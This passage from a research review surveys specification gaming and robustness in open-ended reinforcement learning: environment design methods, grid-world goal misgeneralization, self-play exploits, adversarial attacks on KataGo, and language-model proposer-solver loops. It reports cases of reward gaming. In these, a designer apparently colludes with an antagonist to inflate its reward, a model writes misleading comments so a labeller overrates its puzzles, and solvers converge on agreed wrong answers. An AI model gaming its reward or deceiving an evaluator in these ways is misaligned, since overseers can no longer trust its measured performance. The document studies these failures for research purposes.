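Wang and colleagues compared POET with a gradual curriculum that moved walkers from flat ground towards each target course in small increments, using as many training steps as POET had used along that course's line of ancestors. The curriculum often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short on the harder ones. Without transfers between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. Both findings suggest that skills learned on other branches of POET's search matter. However, the researchers chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, and the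 curriculum's training budget did not include the computation POET had spent on those other branches.

Wang and colleagues used the same reward formula on every course and did not count how often walkers scored highly in ways the designers would have rejected. The crouch disappeared because it failed on stumps and because standing also happened to score higher on flat ground. An unwanted gait that worked on every course would have survived. The paper says that truly open-ended systems need environments that change, "including ultimately the reward function", but the experiment changed only the terrain.

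### A designer rewarded for the gap between two agents

POET uses hand-set thresholds to judge difficulty. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaced these thresholds with a comparison between two learners. Its method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, which is the agent the researchers want to improve, along with an antagonist and a designer that builds the environments. The protagonist and antagonist both attempt each environment. The designer and the antagonist are rewarded with the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference.

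The invented scores below show how this works for four mazes, where an agent earns more if it reaches the goal faster.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding route | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets the most reward from a maze with a short detour, the easiest kind that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist usually can't. Once the protagonist masters detours, that reward disappears and the designer has to build a harder maze. Like the mouse's adversary, the designer gains nothing by walling off the goal.

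Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. PAIRED's agents solved 40 percent of trials in Labyrinth and 18 percent in Maze. Agents trained with domain randomization solved neither, and agents trained against a designer that minimised their score solved 10 percent and 0 percent. The test is a sound independent measure of navigation, but it provides little evidence about gaming, because the agents were rewarded for reaching the goal, which was what the researchers wanted.

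The difference between two agents' scores only approximates regret. Suppose both agents have learned to go to the top-left corner of a maze and ignore the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, both score 0, so the designer gets no reward for a maze in which the protagonist's true regret is 1. The designer therefore has no incentive to build mazes that would expose the habit, unless the antagonist sometimes breaks it.

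The guarantees for PAIRED reflect this weakness. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimises its maximum regret at an equilibrium where the designer and antagonist respond to it as well as any pair could. If instead each of the three simply cannot gain by changing alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

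### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training on high-regret levels prevents goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions, and tested whether it also does so in practice. They built three mazes in which a mouse could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

| Environment | What earns reward | Most training levels | Wrong goal the mouse may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Go to the corner |
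| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish in the same place | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys |

A small share of training levels revealed the difference between the right goal and the wrong one, for example by placing the cheese away from the corner or supplying 10 keys and only 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no revealing levels and with only revealing levels. They measured each mouse's average reward on a separate batch of 256 revealing levels.

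The researchers compared domain randomization with two adaptive methods. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes edited copies of the stored levels. Unlike PAIRED, neither needs a trained designer. To see how much the quality of the regret estimate mattered, they ran each method with a practical estimate and with an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is feasible only in simple environments.

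Domain randomization produced mice with the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10 percent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the adaptive methods produced the right goal at a 1 percent share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

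The adaptive methods worked by training the mouse on revealing levels more often than those levels occurred in the underlying distribution. The mice that failed still earned high rewards on ordinary levels, and on revealing levels they went competently to the corner or the dish, so clumsiness alone does not explain their failure.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the advantage. The adaptive runs took about twice as long because the algorithm has to try levels before choosing among them. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers trained with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the usual number. This fixed the problem when 1 level in 1,000 was revealing. When revealing levels were rarer, domain randomization still did worse than most of the adaptive methods had done after 200 million steps.

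How much the adaptive methods outperform domain randomization depends on how strongly the observations favor the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately biased the mouse towards the dish by encoding the dish's position six times in its observations and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, even domain randomization was fairly robust. The adaptive methods did about equally well with either encoding.

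Adapting the levels also helped only when the algorithm selected levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried versions that instead stored the levels on which the mouse received the least reward. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. Mice trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

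Even the regret-based methods failed in some cases. The replay method cannot store a level that it never encounters, so it broke down when revealing levels were very rare or absent. ACCEL had the same problem when its edits could move walls but not the cheese. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL produced agents with the right goal even though the original distribution contained no revealing levels. This worked only because a person had included that change among the possible edits. Maps of performance in Cheese in the Corner also showed that an otherwise successful mouse did poorly when the cheese was in certain positions.

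These experiments are good evidence that adaptive tasks reduce goal misgeneralization, but because their reward was correct, they do not test specification gaming. Researchers could test it in the same set-up by changing the reward so that it wrongly favours the dish over the cheese on a small share of levels, then counting how often mice trained by each method still go to the cheese. The regret-based methods might do worse than domain randomization, as the earlier example of the faulty sensor and the sponge suggests.

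### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. This estimate is the mouse's highest score so far on a level minus its current average, so it is too low if the mouse has never played the level well.

Suppose a mouse that hoards keys always opens one of the three chests on a revealing level. Its best and average scores are both 1, so its estimated regret, the difference between them, is 0, although a good policy would open two more chests. On an ordinary level with 3 keys, it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5. Its estimated regret there is 0.5, so the algorithm prioritises the ordinary level. ACCEL can make this worse by filling its store with edited copies of these wrongly favoured levels. ACCEL succeeded in the same environment when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate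 rather than from minimising regret.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in widely used methods of environment design. Their estimates of regret correlated with the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The grid-world results, published a year later, partly address this criticism. Training with a practical estimate of regret beat domain randomization in the two cheese environments but failed in the more complicated one.

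Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the agent solves with probability p. A level that it solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 95 percent of the time scores about 0.05, and an impossible one scores 0. This method outperformed existing ones in several environments where the agent either succeeds or fails.

However, learnability may be a poor way to detect wrong goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner never succeeds when the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes have a regret of 1 but a learnability of 0. An algorithm that selects for learnability would not choose them unless the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach for goal misgeneralization.

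### Collusion between the designer and the antagonist

A poor estimate of regret can mislead training by accident, but a learner rewarded for raising the estimate can also exploit its errors. Dharna and colleagues report that this apparently happened when the PAIRED researchers tried the method on a robot control task, where training did not work. The designer could change the resistance of the robot's joints while each agent was moving. It appeared to tell the two agents apart and make the task noticeably harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist.

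Suppose both agents would score 0.7 under the same forces, which would earn the designer nothing. If the designer hampers the protagonist until its score falls to 0.1 and helps the antagonist reach 0.9, the designer earns 0.8, even though the two agents are still equally skilled. The protagonist's true regret may be zero, if no policy could score more than 0.1 under the forces it faces.

Dharna and colleagues never established exactly how the designer distinguished between the agents. They suggest that the agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position and motion revealed which one was in control. The antagonist shares the designer's reward, so it might also have learned to return to states that the designer could recognise.

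The designer was supposed to supply useful challenges, but it widened the measured gap without finding tasks that the protagonist could learn to do better, which is specification gaming. This is only one case, with an incomplete explanation and no reported rate.

PAIRED does not always fail in this way. In the maze experiments, the designer finishes building before either agent enters, so both face the same walls. Dennis and colleagues also succeeded with a one-legged hopping robot, where the designer applied extra forces to the joints at every time step. The resulting agent coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction than one trained against a designer that minimised its score. Letting the designer intervene during an attempt therefore does not always lead to collusion. Fixing the whole sequence of forces in advance would stop the designer from treating the agents differently, but it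 would also stop the designer from responding to what they did.

### Rewards for novelty and interest

Novelty, like regret, can drive a learner towards new challenges. The training program for the Pokémon Red agent rewarded novelty directly. It stored small versions of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen did not closely match any of them. Each screen could earn a reward only once, so the rewarding screens changed with the agent's experience.

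At first the reward for new screens worked as intended, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. It then got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking around. Three independent animations with 10 frames each could produce 1,000 different screens, so the agent could collect rewards without going anywhere. Whidden, who trained the agent, solved the problem by requiring screens to differ more to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

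The agent exploited the formula that defined novelty, which stayed fixed while the reward changed constantly. Dharna and colleagues point out that giving the agent a more abstract description of the screen, such as "flowers are present", would have stopped this trick. They add that the agent might then find another way to produce endless novelty in the abstract descriptions.

An open-ended system can choose from an endless supply of tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that even if the system considers only tasks at which the agent is improving, most of them may be trivial variations, such as collecting four pieces of wood after learning to collect three. It also argues that any formula written to pick out the interesting tasks would be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

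OMNI instead uses a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of data, to choose which tasks are worth learning next. The reasoning is that such models have learned what people find interesting from the large amount of human writing in their training data. In the paper's experiments, agents learned better with tasks chosen this way than with tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

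The system is still subject to Goodhart's law, because the model's judgment is also a measure. It is probably a better measure than the distance between two screens, since a language model is unlikely to rate yet another arrangement of flowers as worth watching. OMNI's agents also have little incentive to fool the model, because they earn rewards for completing tasks and the model only influences which tasks they get. The danger is greater when the system uses the model's judgment of its own outputs to choose which ones to keep.

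Dharna and colleagues describe a case of specification gaming in ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution, and another labels which of ten programming skills the puzzle requires. The system aims to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles in the archive, the first model started to write simple, unrelated programs and add comments at the top that described them as requiring advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the archive appeared to be full of varied puzzles.

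Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labelling model only the solution code, without the comments. The labels then had to depend on the program itself, although misleading names in the code might still influence them. As with the Pokémon agent, the fix came from a person who looked at the system's output and recognised that its measure of variety was wrong.

A foundation model can also help an agent find loopholes in an environment's own test of success. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon, using a language model's assessments of its progress. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and it was credited with success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. But it was staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made the agent's character hallucinate,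 so nearby monsters appeared to change shape at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the test recorded a success.

None of the earlier algorithms tested on this task had found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the reward from the language model led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, better exploration also led the agent to a flaw in a fixed test that weaker agents had missed.

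## Agents trained by competing with each other

Training agents against each other tests the argument that a trick stops working once rivals learn to counter it. The evidence comes from exploits that agents found during training and from attacks that researchers made on the trained agents.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders receive 1 point if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The reward includes no term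 for boxes or ramps.

In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no boundaries. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The seekers lost every time and never learned to counter this. The researchers stopped it themselves by enclosing the area and penalizing agents that strayed too far outside it.

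Within the enclosed area, the two teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag ramps to the forts and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.
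5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the fort.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth, "box surfing", works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box can grab it and move it along with itself. The hiders also found a flaw in the physics that let them push a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

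Box surfing was specification gaming by the researchers' own standard, because they list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the environment and call for ways to generate environments without such unwanted behaviour. Surprising behaviour is not always gaming, though, and the researchers were delighted that agents had learned to use tools without being rewarded for it.

A richer environment did not prevent box surfing. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in simplified versions of the game. Agents reached the sixth stage in every version with randomly placed walls, but never got past the fourth in versions without walls. Box surfing therefore appeared only in the more complex layouts, along with the most sophisticated legitimate play.

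### What it takes for an opponent to stop an exploit

The hiders defended against box surfing by locking the boxes, since a seeker needs an unlocked box to surf on. This left the flaw in the simulator in place. Locking also took up preparation time, and teams of one or two hiders often couldn't lock every box before the seekers were released. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence.

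An opponent learns to counter an exploit only if the exploit makes it lose and it has a move that stops the exploit. In hide-and-seek, the seekers lost when the hiders ran away forever, but they had no move to prevent it. A counter also may not restore the game the designers intended, because it only has to win back reward. For example, a bug led to an odd version of hide-and-seek in which the hiders must first lock up all the furniture. Opponents have no reason to counter an exploit that doesn't affect who wins, as would have been the case if both teams had learned to glide around using the same physics error and neither had gained an advantage.

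In one variant of the game, the seekers earned 3 points for each food pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the rules kept the seekers frozen, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who went too close to the walls, but the hiders trapped the seekers under every version. Whether this was gaming is debatable, since the hiders did protect the food. But the researchers had not intended this behaviour, and the seekers could not learn to resist it because they were unable to move when it happened.

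These results show that specification gaming can still occur when agents are trained by competing with each other. Baker and colleagues did not count exploits or compare their agents with others trained against fixed opponents, so the results do not show whether competition makes gaming rarer.

### A robot that wins lying down

In adversarial tests, researchers freeze a trained agent, the victim, and train a new opponent, the adversary, solely to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated humanoid robots that had learned through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents.

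In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing this. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up, though it had trained for less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and observing those positions made the runner move badly.

To confirm this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value. The runner then won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned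 to kneel, which worked very well against one victim but less well than ordinary play against two others.

The adversary's behaviour resembles specification gaming more than the runner's does, because the adversary won a blocking game without blocking. It had trained against an opponent that could not adapt. When the researchers gave the runner extra training against it, the trick stopped working, as the claim predicts. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won by physically getting in the runner's way. That is much closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so in this case an adapting opponent pushed behaviour towards the intended game.

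### Beating KataGo without playing well

The robots were not very skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had trained through self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but they could consult a copy of KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

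The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stray stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

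The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

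Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer among the strongest players, but even a superhuman player can evidently be part of one. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

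### Losing is different from gaming

KataGo lost these games because it misjudged the board. It was not gaming its objective, since it was rewarded for winning and its designers wanted it to win. The losses show a lack of robustness, meaning that performance collapses under conditions an opponent has chosen to be difficult.

KataGo still chooses moves partly by using a proxy, its network's estimate of the chance of winning, which it learned from self-play. The estimate is excellent on average, but the adversary could steer games towards positions where it was badly wrong. A network trained entirely through competition can therefore make exploitable errors in evaluating positions, even in the game it was trained on.

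### Three attempts at a repair

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo that had more of this training. They also tried two repairs of their own. The table shows how new adversaries performed.

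| Defended program | Attack | Positions the program searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after a nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after a nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
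| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

The arms race is the most relevant fix because both sides adapted. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 percent of the time, but the next adversary usually found a variation of the attack that worked. To a human, these variations look much alike and are equally easy to defend against.

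Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary outside the arms race. It used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defended KataGo and also found a ring attack. But its win rate fell to 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, so the arms race gave partial protection.

More rounds might have helped, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Other search methods may need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training an adversary, searches for situations in which an agent plays badly.

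For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to the ring attack, so convolution is not the cause. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, although the weakness could come from neural networks more generally.

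### Strategies that nobody tries

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In practice, a program learns only from the games its own training produces, so training doesn't penalise a weakness that none of its training partners exploits.

Even a trap that occasionally appears in training has little effect on what the program learns. If it appears in only one training game in 100,000, learning to avoid it would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, but an opponent that set it every time could win every game. The mouse that always went to the corner had the same kind of weakness.

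Wang and colleagues expected self-play to find and remove exploits that are easy to discover. The ring attack is probably hard to discover by accident because a clumsy attempt loses the game, so training would discourage it before it became effective. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing against an opponent with the same strengths and way of judging positions may further discourage exploration.

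KataGo's training opponents would have won games by exploiting its weakness, but they missed it. Opponents are even less likely to correct specification gaming that displeases only the designer, because they gain nothing by punishing it.

Self-play also does little to prepare agents for changes to the rules. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the options of agents that had learned poker and other games through self-play. In the largest poker game, the adversary's choices did 4.8 times as much damage as random removals, and further training did not restore the agents' performance. An ordinary opponent cannot remove options, so this result is little evidence of how well the agents handle legal play.

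### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

Designers can address the problem of untried strategies by training some agents specifically to find them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares it to practising with friends who try to expose a player's flaws rather than beat everyone.

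AlphaStar's league contained three kinds of learner. Main agents trained to beat every other player, including saved copies from earlier in training. Main exploiters trained to beat only the main agents. League exploiters trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league. When a main exploiter beat all the main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reached a time limit, the system saved a copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to find another weakness.

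The main agents also met difficult opponents more often. Vinyals and colleagues explain that, for half of a main agent's games, the system chose a past player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If p is 2, a player that the agent beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01 and one that it beats 30 percent of the time has a weight of 0.49, so the agent meets the second player 49 times as often. The agent therefore regularly trains against rare but effective strategies, even though they would hardly affect its average result over all opponents.

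Exploiters made a large difference in a simplified experiment with one map and one match-up. A league of main agents alone produced players with an Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On a measure of how well a whole league resists exploitation, where higher is better, the three leagues scored 6, 35 and 62 percent, respectively.

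This protection took a lot of computing power, because nine of the full league's 12 learners were exploiters and each learner had its own copy of the training equipment. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players, but they played anonymously online, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agents over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

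The league also relied heavily on human knowledge. All its learners began by imitating human games, and the exploiters were periodically reset to that starting point. Without any human data, the rating in the simplified experiment fell from 1,540 to 149. Exploiters that start from human play may be good at finding the weaknesses a human would find but less likely to find something as strange as the ring attack. The adversary that found it started from a randomly initialised network.

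A more recent experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared training against changing opponents with ordinary single-player training in the fighting game Street Fighter. Researchers froze agents trained in each way, then trained a new opponent to beat each one. The agent from single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained with two-player methods, which included a league. This is fairly direct evidence that training against changing opponents can make agents more robust. But human players could still beat the competitively trained agents rather consistently by staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks.

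## Language models that train on tasks or opponents they generate

Self-play also works with problems instead of board games. One copy of a language model writes problems and another copy tries to solve them. If the writer is rewarded more for problems that the solver finds difficult, the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Researchers call the writer the proposer, the Challenger or the Conjecturer. The solver can game its reward by giving wrong answers that score well, and the proposer can game its reward by writing problems that seem usefully difficult but teach the solver nothing.

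### How a model sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to both write and solve problems about short Python programs. Each problem involves a program, its input and its output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. A Python interpreter runs the program and checks the answer, so no person has to supply the answers. The researchers provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

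The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward for a problem is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.875.

This formula rewards arbitrary problems as well as difficult ones. If a program printed a random digit, the solver would guess wrong nine times out of ten and the program would earn 0.9, but the solver would learn nothing from it. Zhao and colleagues therefore accepted a program only if it ran without errors, avoided certain risky software packages and produced the same output twice. The random-digit program would pass the last check only one time in ten.

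With these checks in place, the method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems collected by people.

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and a solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, so no interpreter is needed to check it. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and it is reduced when the proposer writes similar questions. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

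Training with R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier.

Later work found that both R-Zero's answers and its questions got worse. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of its majority answers fell from 79 to 63 percent. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

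Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove badly posed questions, and scores dropped when they switched it off. But by the fifth round, only 27.6 percent of the questions it kept were valid, a lower share than before filtering. A likely reason is that a question with a missing condition can split the solver's answers just as a difficult one does. The proposer's reward has the same weakness. To test whether invalid questions did harm, *Questioning the Questions* compared training on 1,273 questions, 766 of them valid, with training on the same set after the invalid ones were repaired. It concluded that invalid questions contributed to the solver's decline.

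### Seven versions of one loop

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps a proposer-solver loop from breaking down. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in both roles and varied three parts of the loop:

- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned a reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case, each answer's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that gave that answer.
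- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earned more when the solver failed. The standard for failure was either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
- **The filter.** The system admitted a program for training only if it ran and gave the same output twice, or else admitted everything it could parse.

In the main task, the solver predicted what a Python program would print. The second task used a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression produces exactly one integer. For example, MAX(x, SUB(y, 3)) gives 3 when x is 1 and y is 6. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems for the seven combinations the researchers tried. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

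| Filter | Standard for the proposer | Standard for the solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's own claim | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
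| Off | Proposer's own claim | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every version with the filter learned, even when neither role's reward used the true output, while every version without it ended up far worse than the untrained model. The same split appeared on separate tests of writing code and predicting a program's input.

The tasks kept changing in all seven versions, so the experiment does not compare changing tasks with fixed ones. It does show that changing tasks give no protection by themselves. The versions that worked relied on a human-written rule that stayed the same throughout training.

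### Agreement without correctness

The solver can easily earn a high self-agreement reward with wrong answers. If 15 of its 16 attempts at a problem give 0 and one gives the correct answer, 7, each wrong attempt earns 15/16 and the correct one earns 1/16. Training then makes 0 more likely. Once all 16 attempts give 0, each earns the maximum reward of 1, even though all are wrong. Learning also stops, because the training method relies on comparing attempts at the same problem, and these no longer differ.

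Pu and colleagues tracked this failure by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average self-agreement reward. On Python without the filter, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 training steps. This is an extreme form of specification gaming, since the solver earned nearly the full reward while getting almost every answer wrong. With the filter, the gap stayed near zero.

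The filter probably works because it makes agreement a better proxy for correctness. When a program has one definite output, a reasonably competent solver's correct answers match, while its mistakes tend to differ. If the output instead depends on something arbitrary, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set, any agreement among the attempts reflects only the solver's habits.

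The unfiltered solvers that earned rewards for the true output failed in another way. Pu and colleagues report that these solvers' training pools filled with programs whose output depended on such accidents, so the reward no longer carried useful information. That explains why the solvers stopped learning, but it does not fully explain why their accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01.

The small language helps separate the two failures because its programs never have ambiguous outputs. In that language, without the filter, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, which suggests that ambiguous programs caused their collapse on Python. Solvers rewarded for self-agreement still got worse, so ambiguous outputs cannot fully explain their decline.

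This second task is an imperfect control. Its filter also rejected any expression that failed on one of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero, so switching the filter off still let in worse problems. Each score also comes from only 150 test problems, so the rises from 0.53 to about 0.60 could be due to chance, though the fall to 0.18 is too large to be.

### A proposer that knew the answers

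On Python, when the filter was off and the solver earned rewards for self-agreement, using the true output to reward the proposer made the system collapse in fewer steps. It ended near zero with or without this change. Pu and colleagues call the faster collapse the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner and more sharply defined programs, which made it easier for the solver to reach a consensus, correct or not.

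The difference in speed is clear, but the explanation is less certain. Pu and colleagues also argue that solvers agree most easily on ambiguous programs, which suggests that a proposer of clean programs should slow the collapse. In addition, on the small language, the version with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18. The safer conclusion is that making one role's reward more accurate does not protect a loop in which the other role's reward is easy to game.

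### How much a filter can leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues let a random share of the rejected programs into training. They ran this test on the version in which neither reward depended on the true output.

| Share of rejected programs admitted | Accuracy on Python test problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The gap between self-agreement and correctness was an earlier warning sign, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 when the share was only 5 percent. A broader average over several kinds of test fell later. At a share of 40 percent, it was still slightly above its starting value, although the solver could no longer do the task it was training on. An independent measure can therefore miss gaming if it covers too many unrelated abilities.

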